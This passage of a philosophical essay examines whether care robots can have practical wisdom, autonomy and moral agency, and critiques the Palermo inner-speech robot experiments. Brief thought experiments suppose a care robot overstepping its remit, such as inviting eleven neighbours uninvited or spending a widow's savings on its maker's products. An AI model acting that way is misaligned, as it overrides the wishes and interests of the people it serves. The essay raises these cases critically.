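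Sociomorphing also requires that the perceived capacities exist. The widow is perceiving a capacity if she correctly thinks that the robot waits for her to finish, but she is projecting if she thinks that it grieves with her and it doesn't. The two may feel the same to her, so somebody has to examine the robot to find out which she is doing. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) draws a related distinction between human-likeness in a user's perception and human-likeness in a robot's design, which it calls "anthropomimesis". The two need different remedies, since a manufacturer can remove a sad face, but correcting a mistaken belief means talking to the person who holds it.

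*Social robots as depictions of social agents* offers a third explanation, that a robot depicts a social agent much as a puppet depicts a character. An audience can weep for a puppet while knowing that it is made of cloth, which would explain how people can chat with a robot and then switch it off. The comparison also sensibly directs blame away from the robot, since nobody blames a puppet for an insult.

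In *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing* (2023), Seibt calls the model a major advance but thinks it covers only one possible phase of people's dealings with robots. Robots can carry out some basic social actions but may only depict others. The care robot's reminder supports this view, because it is an actual reminder that tells the widow her tablet is due, and she can act on it. Its condolence is more plausibly a depiction. The titles of other commentaries claim that anthropomorphism explains the interactions better, or that people treat social robots as real social agents. All of these accounts might be true of different people, or of one person at different times. A depiction can also become a deception, for example if a woman with dementia forgets that she is watching a kind of puppet.

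These theories concern how people perceive robots. If every resident in a care home experienced the robot as understanding, that would be a fact about the residents, and the nurse would still have to check whether the robot could tell which medicines could be delayed.

### Virtual moral agency

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) draws on how people judge each other to argue that appearances deserve more weight than this.

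1. On the standard account, only a being with certain mental capacities, such as free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, is morally responsible.
2. Nobody can look into another mind to check for them.
3. People hold each other responsible all the same, and so do courts, on the basis of how someone appears and behaves.
4. People may therefore treat robots in the same way, if robots come to appear as moral agents.

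He calls what people ascribe on this basis *virtual* moral agency and *virtual* responsibility, and applies both terms to humans too. People may ascribe them to a robot to the extent that it appears similar to humans. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, he does not make the conditions for moral agency less human. The robot must appear to be a free, self-conscious and rational agent with moral sensitivity and imagination, although it need not be one.

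In 2009, Coeckelbergh believed that no robot passed this test or was likely to soon. He thought people should blame users and designers until one did. A robot that can discuss whether to disturb a grieving woman might now pass with some people, at least for the length of a conversation. People could then direct virtual blame at it, which requires only that the robot appear unhappy when someone scolds it. Coeckelbergh sees little benefit in virtual punishment. It might satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but he suspects it would make society less humane.

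The argument is weakest at the step from the third claim to the fourth. Jurors use appearances as *evidence* of what the defendant knew and intended. If a letter turns up showing that he rehearsed his tears, they change their minds about him. Coeckelbergh could answer that the letter is one more appearance, and he does say that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. But the jurors value the letter because they learn from it what the tears concealed, which is hard to explain if only the appearance counts.

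### A robot that looks wise and a box that judges well

Suppose a manufacturer sells two care robots. One has a kind face, pauses before it speaks and says things like "Grief keeps its own time." It picks these sayings at random whenever it detects a sad voice, and it delays every tablet by an hour, even when the delay is dangerous. The other is a grey box with a small screen. It detects the repeated anniversary, checks whether the medicine can wait, alerts the nurse and gives its reasons in plain text.

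If appearance means only looks and manner, then on Coeckelbergh's view the robot with the face has more moral agency, although the box judges far better. But he also counts performance as appearance, which gives him a good reply. The robot with the face would seem less wise after a week of bad delays, and a nurse who read the box's messages might come to trust it as she would a colleague.

However, the family can't always wait a week, because the first delay of a dangerous medicine could harm the widow. They would do better to have someone test both robots and read their code beforehand, which would show what the robots can do, however they come across in the sitting room. Similarity to humans is also a poor guide to how good a judgement is. Many people hesitate and sound concerned but still judge badly, and the box might judge well without doing either.

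Véliz's worry that companies will escape blame applies here too, because a manufacturer could shift some blame onto a robot by giving it a friendlier face. Coeckelbergh asks how a robot might share responsibility with people, and doesn't say that people would escape it. But a friendlier face costs little to add, and the virtual blame that falls on a robot doesn't compensate anyone.

His account supports claims about a robot's manners better than claims about its competence. The widow isn't necessarily confused when she thanks the robot with the face or tells it off, because she responds to her neighbours on the same kind of evidence. But the nurse can't learn anything about the robot's decisions from her thanks. OASIS distinguishes the two machines more clearly. The robot with the face displays understanding, while the box may functionally replicate much of it but displays no sympathy. A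 family that wants both company and safety for the widow might reasonably choose neither machine.

### When simulating is the same as doing

Could a good enough simulation of a social act be that act? Simulating something is sometimes the same as doing it. A calculator that simulates adding 7 and 5 has added them, and a computer that simulates running a program is running it. But a simulated fire does not burn anything. Bringsjord built "zombie" robots on the assumption that wise behaviour could be present without experience. If it can, one may wonder whether such robots would lack anything other than experience.

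The cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard thinks something else is missing. Hakli and Seibt, whose collection includes his chapter, summarise his argument, which starts from physics.

1. Some systems exist only while energy and material keep flowing through them. A candle flame is one, and a living body is another. Physicists call such systems *far from equilibrium*.
2. Living things also act to keep themselves going. Their processes can therefore succeed or fail *for them*, which a stone's cannot.
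3. This gives them a stake in the world, meaning interests that can go well or badly.
4. Social life depends on unspoken shared understandings, as when two pedestrians pass each other without a collision. People's interests drive them to establish these understandings and repair them when they break down.
5. Present robots have no stake in the world, so they simulate social behaviour without being social.

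Bickhard allows that a robot with the right far-from-equilibrium organisation could be genuinely social. He gives two reasons why the difference between simulated and real sociality matters in the meantime. Simulated sociality might lack the potential of real social relations to develop and have a history, and the ethics of how people and robots treat one another may depend on which of the two is involved.

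A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low acts to keep itself going, but its survival is not at stake as an animal's is. If it fails to recharge, it sits undamaged until someone plugs it in, while an animal that fails to eat dies. A harder question is whether a stake has to begin with survival. Zebrowski and McGraw cite Ezequiel Di Paolo's suggestion that artificial systems might acquire meaning through habits, or a way of life, instead of through metabolism. A robot whose routines with the widow sustained each other, and which worked to restore them after a disruption, would have something to lose in this sense. It is less clear whether it would mind losing them. A carer's concern for the widow also does not seem to be about the carer's own survival, even if only a living thing could have that concern.

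If Bickhard is right, a present-day robot takes no real part in a relationship with the widow. It could still judge correctly whether her tablet can wait, since that decision may be more like addition, which a computer can actually perform, than like fire, which it can only simulate. His argument applies more to repairing the relationship after a quarrel. A carer who has spoken sharply wants to put things right, and will notice over the next few days whether the widow has forgiven her. A robot could apologise and track the widow's tone of voice for a week, but its makers would have to tell it when the quarrel was over, or give it a score as a substitute for wanting to know whether she had forgiven it.

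## How practical wisdom, autonomy and agency depend on one another

An experienced carer usually judges well, governs herself and is responsible for what she does. Whether a machine with one of these traits must also have the others depends on whether practical wisdom, autonomy and moral agency are meant in a full or a weaker sense. Full practical wisdom is Aristotle's virtue, and the weaker version is a functional equivalent of it. Full autonomy is governing oneself, while the weaker version is running unsupervised. Full moral agency includes being open to blame, and the weaker version is the kind of agency that Sullins ascribed to some robots in 2006.

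### Acting without practical wisdom

Aristotle observed that young people can be good at mathematics but lack the experience that practical wisdom requires. They are still old enough to deliberate and to be held responsible for what they do. If a nineteen-year-old in her first week as a carer bullies a widow into taking a tablet because it is charted for eight o'clock, she does wrong and deserves some blame, though a nurse with twenty years' experience would deserve more. So a person can be a moral agent in the full sense without being practically wise.

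Even small children are answerable to some extent. Aristotle says that people praise and blame voluntary actions, while they pardon and sometimes pity involuntary ones. He adds that children and the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose, since choice involves deliberation. Carron (2019), in *Aristotle on Blaming Animals*, infers that children and animals are "weak ethical agents". On his reading, a voluntary action must start in the agent, be under her conscious control, and not result from ignorance of the circumstances. A two-year-old who bites her brother meets all three conditions. A man blown into his neighbour by a gust of wind fails the first, because the movement did not start in him. A plant's growth starts in the plant but fails the second, because the plant doesn't consciously control it.

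Carron argues that adults are answerable for more than this. A man may be so irascible that he can no longer stop himself shouting, but he still deserves blame because his own earlier actions helped to make him irascible. A child has not yet formed a character in this way and answers only for the bite. Terence Irwin, by contrast, holds that moral responsibility requires the ability to choose, which excludes both children and animals, while Martha Nussbaum includes children but not animals. The nineteen-year-old carer can choose, so she is an agent on any of these readings.

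Children are weak agents, but robots differ from them in what they lack. A child wants things and consciously pursues them, but cannot yet reason well about what to do. A care robot with a planner compares options and predicts their effects, which is at least similar to deliberation, but it may want nothing and be conscious of nothing. If so, it fails Carron's condition of conscious control, which many animals meet. Aristotle's view that agents can lack wisdom therefore does not support the idea that they can lack minds.

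Sullins accepts agents without minds. His three conditions don't require a robot to judge well, and a robot can meet them whether its seemingly deliberate behaviour does harm or good. He can therefore consistently require artificial phronesis only of *human-equivalent* moral agents.

The nineteen-year-old carer is a human moral agent, so if she lacks phronesis, it is unclear why human-equivalent agency should require it. Whether it does depends on how common phronesis is. Sullins says that most humans have it, though they need practice to master it. In that sense, the carer has a little, and a machine with none would fall short of her. Vallor says that phronesis is rare even in humans, if Aristotle is correct. In that case a machine could equal most human moral agents without it, and Sullins's claim would hold only for machines meant to equal the best humans. On either view, a moral agent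 needs some judgement, since someone who could never tell whether anything was cruel could hardly be blamed for cruelty.

### An adviser who never acts

Suppose the widow's family telephones a retired nurse whenever they don't know what to do about the tablets. She is always right, but she never visits. Aristotle uses the word *synesis*, translated as "understanding", for the ability to judge soundly what other people say about practical matters. It has the same subject matter as practical wisdom, but practical wisdom issues commands, whereas understanding "only judges".

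The nurse probably has practical wisdom too, because she has her own life to manage and because giving advice is itself an action. For example, she has to decide whether to tell the daughter tonight that her mother's memory is getting worse. A machine that could only answer questions would be a clearer case of an adviser without practical wisdom.

Such a machine would not be practically wise in the full sense, and giving it an arm to carry out its own advice would not change that. Aristotle says that intellect by itself moves nothing. Action begins with choice, which combines desire with reasoning, and a good choice needs right desire as well as true reasoning. The arm would let the machine's conclusions have effects, but it would not give it a desire for the widow's good.

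The adviser could have much of what practical wisdom requires in the weakened sense. Sullins asks for a system that interacts ethically with people, even in novel situations, and answering a worried daughter is an interaction. So the functional equivalent of wisdom does not require the ability to do anything besides answer people.

Good advice is weak evidence that a machine would act well. A carer talking to a widow has to notice halfway through a sentence that she is becoming upset, and stop talking. When a machine only advises, the person asking notices such things for it and chooses which facts to mention. If the widow's daughter asks for advice but forgets that it is the anniversary of her father's death, the machine will answer as though it were an ordinary evening. A family that had found the machine's advice excellent would need to test it again before letting it look after anyone.

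### An official who has to follow orders

Now suppose that the night supervisor of a care home judges well but has little discretion. The rules require him to wake any resident who has missed a dose. The widow has finally fallen asleep, and he thinks waking her would be unkind and pointless, but he wakes her anyway.

A supervisor who obeys a rule he dislikes may still have practical wisdom. He may have concluded that residents would be in more danger if every supervisor ignored the rules he disliked. In that case he chooses to obey, and the same judgement would lead him to refuse an order to do something vile. But if he obeys only from fear or habit, he is like the people Aristotle describes who do what the law requires without being just.

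The supervisor is also responsible for waking her. Carron discusses Aristotle's example of sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. No one would do this in normal conditions, but in the storm the decision is still up to the sailors. The supervisor's position is similar if he would lose his job by refusing. Practical wisdom therefore requires the ability to choose, but not freedom from pressure. If somebody had locked him in his office, he would have been just as wise but unable to help the widow.

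A robot could have a weakened version of this combination. Its planner might recommend letting the widow sleep, while a fixed rule overrides the planner and makes the robot wake her. Whether it has artificial phronesis would then depend on whether we test its recommendations or its conduct, since an engineer could find good judgement in the recommendations that never benefits the widow. But the robot cannot respect the rule, protest against it or resign, so we cannot infer anything about its judgement from its obedience. The rule does not reduce its operational autonomy, because nobody is directing it while it wakes her.

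Full moral agency doesn't require operational autonomy, although agency in Sullins's weakened sense does. For example, a trainee whose manager dictates every step through an earpiece can still refuse an order to slap a resident, and is to blame if she obeys.

### Whether practical wisdom is a skill

For Aristotle, practical wisdom leads to choice and cannot exist without good character. Sullins calls it a skill. If he is right, practical wisdom should be separable from the agent's aims, just as a cruel person can be good at chess.

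Aristotle's point about deliberate error counts against this, and so does his remark that a person can forget a state that consists only of reasoning, but not practical wisdom. A retired interpreter may forget her Spanish, but it would be very odd for her to say she had forgotten how to treat grieving people decently. A robot could lose its good judgement overnight if its manufacturer restored an older version of the software, which suggests that this judgement was a skill rather than practical wisdom.

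Aristotle also observes that pleasure and pain distort people's judgements about what to do, though not their judgements about triangles, and he credits temperance with preserving practical wisdom. This seems to help Sullins, because a robot that feels neither would not need temperance and so might judge well without the character that protects good judgement in people. However, its designers can distort its choices in a similar way by rewarding it for every tablet swallowed, and they would need good character to notice this and stop.

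The two accounts need not conflict if they describe different things. Bringsjord's "zombie" robot, for instance, could have the skill without the virtue.

### Choosing one's own goals and judging badly

A care robot might decide, without being told, that the widow is lonely and that her loneliness matters more than her tablets. If it then invited eleven neighbours to visit on the evening of the anniversary, it would have set its own goal, and a kind one, but badly misjudged what she needs.

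Sullins calls a robot's autonomy "effective" to the extent that the robot achieves its goals, and he thinks we can ascribe more agency to a robot with more effective autonomy. By that measure, a robot that fills the widow's sitting room with guests by seven o'clock has more agency than one that sends the invitations to the wrong addresses, even though the widow didn't want visitors. Effective autonomy is close to what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to achieve a goal whether or not the goal is good.

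Choosing a goal doesn't make a robot morally autonomous, and moral autonomy wouldn't guarantee good judgement. A carer may have adopted honesty as a principle for reasons she fully understands. When a woman with dementia asks each evening where her husband is, the carer tells her that he is dead. The carer could talk about him without lying, but this doesn't occur to her. Kant thought that no number of rules could replace judgement. The carer needs some judgement to apply her principle at all, but she can govern herself by it without being wise.

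Full practical wisdom seems to require some kind of self-government, because a wise person chooses good acts for their own sake and doesn't merely carry out someone else's principles. But Aristotle doesn't ask her to think of herself as giving a moral law, so she need not be autonomous in exactly Kant's sense.

### The package view

On one influential view, most of the capacities in these cases must occur together. Seibt describes a Cartesian picture on which self-consciousness, freedom, intentionality, normative agency (acting under norms), and epistemic and moral autonomy are "a package deal". One might defend this view as follows. To follow a norm, a being has to understand it, which requires thoughts that are about something. It must also be able to break the norm, which requires freedom. To hold itself to the norm, it must recognise its conduct as its own, which requires self-consciousness.

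If this is right, a robot that lacks one of these capacities lacks them all. Showing that robots are not self-conscious would also show that they never act under norms, and anyone convinced that a robot does act under norms would have to believe that it is free.

Seibt rejects the package because of how people respond to robots. She argues that a decade of experiments has shown people accept robots as social partners and even attribute moral standing to them. She thinks these reactions, if sincere, are evidence against the package and against theories that count only beings with the whole package as social. She has in mind, for example, sociality without self-consciousness, and normative agency with great economic power but no freedom. Such cases suit the part-by-part descriptions she proposed in *Towards an ontology of simulated social interaction* (2017).

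The experiments show that people will treat something as a partner without requiring it to have the whole set of capacities. They don't show that the robot has any of them, since people can be sincerely mistaken, as when someone asks a statue for help. Children and animals are better evidence that the capacities can occur separately, because they act voluntarily and have social lives but little or no moral autonomy. A defender could reply that only the full versions of the capacities have to occur together. This is plausible for some of them, since nobody could govern herself by moral principles without being a moral agent. Even a convinced Cartesian can accept that the nineteen-year-old carer lacks practical wisdom, because it isn't part of the set.

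Seibt also points out that Western democracies rely on this picture of the self to justify moral and political authority, so giving it up could have consequences far beyond robotics. A program that trades shares according to the rules of an exchange may already have economic power without freedom, and someone has to decide what sort of agent it is.

### Acting on another's behalf

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish three kinds of agency in *Artefactual agency and artefactual moral agency* (2014). Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* explains them with examples.

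- *Causal agency*: the artefact makes a real difference to what happens, in combination with the people who make and use it. The system that keeps a spacecraft pointing in the right direction has this. A hammer does not, because nobody has built the specification of a task into it.
- *Acting for someone*: the artefact performs a task in a person's place, within set limits but without instructions for every step. Trading platforms now do what people once telephoned a stockbroker to do.
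- *Autonomous agency*: the agent chooses freely how to act. Johnson and Noorman think that moral agency depends on this kind of autonomy and that only humans have it. They allow engineers to go on using the word in its operational sense.

The care robot's medicine lock has causal agency, and the robot acts for the daughter when it reports a refusal. Comparing the robot to a human representative is only an analogy, because a human representative has duties of her own and can refuse an instruction. But the analogy is useful because it raises the question of whom the robot represents. Tollon mentions that some legal systems forbid lawyers to represent clients whose interests conflict. A robot that keeps the widow company, reports on her to her daughter and collects data for its manufacturer might have three clients with conflicting interests.

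Johnson and her co-authors also argue that performing the same function doesn't make two things morally the same. Their example is a traffic light and an officer directing traffic. If the officer waves a lorry into a crowd, he may have committed a crime, whereas a light that turns green at the wrong moment has malfunctioned. This is a good objection to inferring full moral agency from function alone, but it doesn't apply to the claim that a machine could have a functional equivalent of good judgement, because that claim is only about function.

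Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, divide agency into basic, autonomous and moral. They set a strict standard for basic agency, arguing that current AI has no genuine agency because it works within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This description fits a trading platform better than a language model that plans its own steps, though people still give the model its task. Formosa and his colleagues do not rule out a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

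### What each combination justifies

In the table, trust means relying on someone's judgement, and delegation means letting them act on it without asking first. Blame means holding them at fault for a harm, not just identifying them as its source.

| Case | Practical wisdom | Autonomy | Moral agency | What this justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced carer | Full | Full | Full | Trust, delegation and blame |
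| Carer in her first week | Lacking | Full | Full | Blame, and delegation of simple tasks |
| Machine that only advises | Weakened | Little | None | Trust in its advice on matters like those tested |
| Robot that judges well unsupervised | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Trust and delegation on matters like those tested |
| Robot that invites the neighbours | Lacking | Weakened | Weakened | None |
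| Imagined machine with a conscience and poor judgement | Lacking | Full | Full | Possibly blame |

People can be right to trust a machine that they could never rightly blame, because trust depends mainly on practical wisdom, and a weakened form of that wisdom may be enough, whereas blame depends on full agency. If the machine makes a mistake, they have to look for fault among those who built it or put it in charge.

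The last row includes the word "possibly" because no machine could belong in it if Hakli and Mäkelä are right that being engineered rules out responsibility.

People go wrong when they establish a weakened version and then draw a conclusion that needs the full one. Suppose a manufacturer tests its robot on 500 invented cases of refused medicine, and a panel of nurses approves every decision. A salesman might then argue:

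1. The robot has practical wisdom.
2. According to Aristotle, anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues.
3. So the robot is honest and just.
4. So it is safe to let the robot manage the widow's savings.

The tests support the first claim only in the weakened sense, and only for medicine. Aristotle's claim is about the full virtue, which includes wanting the right things. A robot could pass all 500 tests and still lack that virtue. For example, it might spend her savings on its manufacturer's other products.

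Saying that AI acts "on its own" can involve the same mistake. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) observe that when people talk this way, an object's power to cause things seems to turn into the intentional action of a conscious being. A similar objection applies to Sullins's claim that robots meeting his conditions will have moral rights, because those conditions require only apparent intentions and beliefs. Tollon notes that one justification for a minimum voting age is that a voter should be able to make an informed choice. A program that only seemed to make informed choices would not qualify to vote on that basis.

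Seibt, citing Hakli, warns that relaxing the requirements for calling something "social" affects many of the inferences we draw from the word. The same is true of "wise", "autonomous" and "agent", so anyone who weakens one of these concepts has to check which of the usual conclusions still follow.

It is also a mistake to conclude that a robot lacks the weakened version because it lacks the full one. Sison and Redín may be right that no machine acts voluntarily, but the family would still have to see how their robot handles cases like hers to find out whether it will misjudge tonight's tablet.

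## Robots that reason aloud and the people who work with them

A family could learn more about how its care robot handles refused tablets if the robot talked through each decision as it made it. Antonio Chella, Arianna Pipitone and their colleagues at the University of Palermo have built robots that do this. They call this inner speech, after people's silent self-talk, although the robots speak aloud so that people can hear them. They regard it as a step towards artificial phronesis, which Sullins proposed as the functional equivalent of practical wisdom, and he has worked with them on some of the research.

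Chella and colleagues hypothesize that teams of people and machines will produce more ethical outcomes if the machine can share its reasoning with its human partner. They also hypothesize that this sharing will increase people's *warranted* ethical trust in the machine. Trust is warranted only if the machine deserves it, so a rise in trust would not be enough to confirm the second hypothesis. People might wrongly trust a robot that explained its mistakes pleasantly. Testing either hypothesis therefore requires measuring how good the decisions are, as well as recording what people thought of the robot.

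### How the robot talks to itself

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought children acquire inner speech from other people. A caregiver tells a child how to do a simple task, and the child repeats the instructions aloud while doing it and eventually says them silently. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) starts from this account. Other researchers had already tried to model inner speech on computers. According to *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, Steels argued that an agent can find and repair faults in its language by processing its own speech as though it had heard it, and Clowes added that inner speech directs attention and regulates behavior.

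The Palermo robot feeds its speech back to itself in the same way. Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *What robots want?*, installed the system on Pepper, a humanoid robot, using ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human thinking. The robot and a human partner laid a lunch table together, following a simple etiquette that puts the napkin on the plate. Suppose the partner says, "Place the napkin on the fork." The robot then goes through these steps:

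1. *Perception.* Speech-recognition software turns the sound into words, and the robot picks out "place", "napkin", "on" and "fork".
2. *Working memory.* The robot looks up these words in its declarative memory, a store of facts that its designers have written, and assembles the command.
3. *Generated self-talk.* A rule that matches the command makes the robot say, "I have to place the napkin on the fork."
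4. *Rehearsal.* The robot takes in its own sentence as a new input. This triggers another rule, and the robot asks itself what the etiquette requires. It finds no stored fact that puts a napkin on a fork, so it says that the position breaks the etiquette.
5. *Action.* The loop continues until no rule calls for another sentence, and the robot then starts the routines that move its arm.

In this case the loop leads the robot to ask its partner, "Sorry, do you desire that?" If the partner says yes, the robot raises the value it gives to the action, announces that it prefers to follow the partner's desire, and tries to put the napkin on the fork.

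Pipitone and Chella call this a little dilemma. The robot detects it by determinative judgement, which means comparing a request with a rule it already has. It then resolves the dilemma with a second rule, that a confirmed wish outweighs etiquette. This rule is sensible for napkins, but a care robot that applied it to medicine would give a second dose to anyone who confirmed that they wanted one. The self-talk doesn't help the robot notice the difference between napkins and medicine, because the designers fixed its knowledge in advance and it cannot learn new concepts. The robot also had no working vision in these trials, and it understood only commands made up of a verb, an object and a location.

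The self-talk gives a fairly accurate view of how the robot reasons, because each sentence helps determine the next. A partner who hears the robot mention etiquette therefore knows that it has checked the etiquette. Pipitone and colleagues also mention work in which a robot used inner speech to infer that the figure in a mirror was itself. The robot can reach that conclusion by reasoning about concepts, so the inference doesn't show that it is self-conscious.

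### Sixty trials with one partner

In the 2021 experiment, a single participant worked with the robot through 30 trials with inner speech and 30 without. Each set included 20 trials with a planned problem. The participant asked for an object that was already on the table or for a position that broke the etiquette, or part of the robot was not working properly.

| Measure | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
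|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials the participant judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time spent resolving conflicts | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Average time before the robot began the action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

The apparently large difference in success depends on how Pipitone and Chella counted. When the talking robot asked about the napkin, got a "yes" and put it on the fork, they counted the trial as a success. When the silent robot received the same request, they counted a failure whether it refused or put the napkin on the fork. The talking robot did better partly because it could ask its partner what to do. A robot without self-talk could have asked "Are you sure?" and done as well on that trial. To find out what self-talk contributes, the experimenters would have to let both robots ask the question but only one talk to itself.

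The transparency figures are based on one participant's yes-or-no judgments. This person could usually follow what the talking robot was doing, as one would expect, since the robot was describing it. Other people might find constant commentary confusing. Talking also slows the robot down on easy tasks. When the participant asked for the napkin and there was no conflict, the talking robot took 29 seconds to begin, compared with 5 seconds for the silent one.

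### Self-talk from a script

Two years later, in a 2023 experiment, Pipitone and colleagues studied how a robot's inner speech affects people's opinion of it. The 51 participants were mostly students of engineering or psychology, and none had ever met a robot in person. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a Pepper robot with inner speech or to one that spoke only to its partner. Because of the pandemic, the table was a picture on a tablet, where participants dragged the cutlery into place or ticked a box to ask the robot to do it. Before and after the task, they filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted robots and how they perceived them.

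The researchers wrote the robot's lines in advance so that everyone who did the same thing would hear the same words. Their software gave each event on the tablet a number, used it to retrieve a sentence from a list, and used that sentence to retrieve the next. If a participant called Bill asked the robot to put the knife to the left of the plate, it said to itself that he either didn't know the rule or was testing it, and then asked him whether he really wanted to break the rule. If he said no, it moved the knife to the right, remarking that knives are dangerous but can't hurt a robot. A double effect in the voice and rainbow-coloured lights marked the lines meant to be thoughts.

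This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it removed most of what inner speech was meant to reveal. In the full architecture, the robot explores a network of related concepts and says aloud which ones it finds. In the simplified version, it read out the next item on the list, so it would have said the same words about Bill even if his role had been different.

Trust rose by almost the same amount in both groups, from 65.6 to 74.5 with inner speech and from 67.8 to 76.4 without it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Pipitone and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting a robot may have hidden any smaller effect, and that laying a table involved too little risk to test trust. Inner speech seemed to affect two of the five impressions they measured, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Perceived animacy, or how alive the robot seemed, rose from 3.20 to 3.76 with inner speech, but only from 3.46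 to 3.51 without. Perceived intelligence rose from 3.89 to 4.18 with inner speech and fell from 4.16 to 4.02 without. Inner speech had no significant effect on how human-like, likeable or safe the robot seemed.

Even these two effects are uncertain. Their *p*-values were 0.02 and 0.04, and neither would pass the strictest common correction for testing six measures at once. The groups were also uneven, 33 people against 18, because many in the control group dropped out after the first questionnaire, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The thinking robot was also chatty and often ironic, while the other gave formal feedback, so participants may have been responding to its humor rather than to its reasoning aloud.

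If the effect on perceived intelligence is real, it should worry anyone who wants trust in robots to be warranted. The robot with inner speech knew no more about laying tables than the other one, and the extra lines did not add a real capacity. Participants who thought it more intelligent were therefore not sociomorphing, in the sense of perceiving a capacity the robot had.

### Lunch in a nursing home

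The 2025 study by Pipitone, Seidita, Sullins and Chella was about the human partner's practical wisdom. Participants played a virtual game in which they and a robot prepared for an important lunch in a nursing home. The participant set a place for a resident with Alzheimer's disease, and the robot set one for a diner without special needs. One group worked with a robot that had inner speech, and a control group worked with a robot that did not. Both groups then answered a questionnaire.

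According to *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, the researchers' summary for general readers, the robot's inner dialogue "effectively stimulated phronesis". Participants who heard it were more aware of which choices were appropriate and showed more empathy with the resident, even if they had no caregiving experience. In their abstract, Pipitone and colleagues more cautiously call the results preliminary and promising.

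Someone laying a place for a person with Alzheimer's disease might need to notice that a sharp knife is a danger, or that a full set of cutlery will confuse him. Noticing such things is part of moral perception. If the robot's talk helped people do this, that is useful, but it is a much smaller result than developing phronesis, which takes long experience. Better evidence of phronesis would be that participants looked after a different resident more thoughtfully a month later, without the robot present.

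The comparison with a robot "functioning in traditional way" also doesn't show which feature of the talk mattered. Hearing a robot reflect on a meal for someone with dementia probably makes people think about dementia, but a printed card on the table might have reminded them just as well. Or perhaps overhearing a thought works better than reading an instruction because people dislike being told what to do. The researchers' summary does mention that participants felt free to express their concerns without being judged. Adding a third group that saw only the card would help decide between these explanations.

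Whatever the explanation, the effect was on the people, and it doesn't show that the robot has practical wisdom. A novel about dementia can also make readers more sensitive to someone with the condition, without having practical wisdom itself. The game didn't test whether the robot could judge what the resident with Alzheimer's disease required, because the robot's task was to serve the diner who had no special needs. The summary itself describes some aspects of practical wisdom as "deeply human". It also claims that people tend to trust a thinking robot more because it is no longer a black box, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment, where trust grew just as much without inner speech.

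### A surgeon, a novice and a surgical table

Because a misplaced fork harms nobody, the group next tried a task in which mistakes matter more. In *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery*, Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues (2026) had a Pepper robot teach people where to place instruments for blood vessel surgery, again using a picture on a tablet. The two participants were a vascular surgeon and a person with no medical background, so no nurse took part despite the title.

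The pilot used a fuller version of the rehearsal loop than the 2023 script. When a participant touched the suture scissors, the robot looked up the linked facts in its memory and said that the scissors are for cutting sutures in the middle phase of the operation and belong at the fourth point of the second row. The words "cut sutures" then led it to look up sutures and say that the patient has stitches. "Stitches" led it to say that they are for sewing wounds, and it continued until it found no more facts. The first sentence contains what a learner needs to know. The later ones are true but don't help anyone lay the table, and the loop has no way to detect this. The robot therefore shows little of what Sullins calls phronesis, which he describes as a skill of selection.

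Each participant had one lesson with inner speech and then one without. Both rated the first lesson higher on everything, including how reassuring the robot was (4 against 2 out of 5) and trust (4 against 3). The surgeon rated the robot's transparency 5 with inner speech and 3 without, and the novice rated it 4 and 3. The largest difference was in how much the novice felt the lesson had reinforced what he or she had learned, which scored 5 with inner speech and 2 without.

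These scores are almost no evidence of whether inner speech works. If two people each picked a preferred lesson at random, both would choose the first lesson a quarter of the time. Inner speech always came in the first lesson, when the robot was newest to the participants, and the second lesson dealt with a different operation. Most of the questions asked whether the first lesson had been better than the second, which encourages people to agree. The robot also commented on whether the participant had placed each instrument correctly in the first lesson but not in the second, and a tutor can give that feedback without inner speech. The scores for learning measure how much the participants thought they had learned. The short test after the lessons was meant to make them aware of what they knew, not to grade them.

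Pipitone and colleagues do not draw statistical conclusions from the pilot, but a study of this size can still show that the equipment works, that a surgeon finds the stored knowledge sensible, and that newcomers need a little time to get used to the tablet. The surgeon noticed slight changes in the robot's pitch between the lessons, which could distract other people too. A larger study could give half the participants the silent lesson first and count how many instruments each person placed correctly. It could also compare inner speech with the same information given as ordinary instruction.

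None of the four experiments shows that inner speech improves a robot's moral judgement. Pipitone and Chella's comes closest because it counts what the robot achieved, but the participant made the judgement about the napkin. Chella and colleagues' first hypothesis, however, is about teams, and a team can reach better outcomes because its human member has become more attentive. The nursing-home study therefore tentatively supports that hypothesis, though not the idea that the robot was wise.

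### Losing judgement through lack of practice

A robot's remarks can make people more attentive, but letting it make decisions for them may make them less so. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman warn that people who hand practical judgements to AI will gradually lose their own practical wisdom. They base this on Aristotle's idea that the distinctive function of human beings is to use reason well. Their argument as Yang presents it, with the step about AI written out, is roughly as follows.

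1. Human beings flourish by exercising reason well, and practical wisdom is a crucial part of doing so.
2. People acquire practical wisdom and the other virtues by exercising their judgement over and over again.
3. AI is taking over judgements that people used to make, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and how to share out resources.
4. So people will exercise their judgement less.
5. So they will lose some of their practical wisdom, and with it part of what makes a human life go well.

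Eisikovits and Feldman ask what would be left to worry about if AI's decisions became fairer than ours, and this loss is their answer. Showing that a program makes fairer decisions about loans therefore doesn't refute them. Fairness might still matter more than the loss, since an applicant whom a prejudiced banker would have turned down has little reason to care about the banker's moral development.

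A utilitarian would reject the first premise, since she values good judgement for its results. She could still accept a more modest version of the argument, that people need to stay able to judge well in the cases that machines get wrong. The second premise is plausible but leaves open how much practice is enough. A nurse makes hundreds of small judgements on every shift, and she will not become callous because a robot has taken over a few of them.

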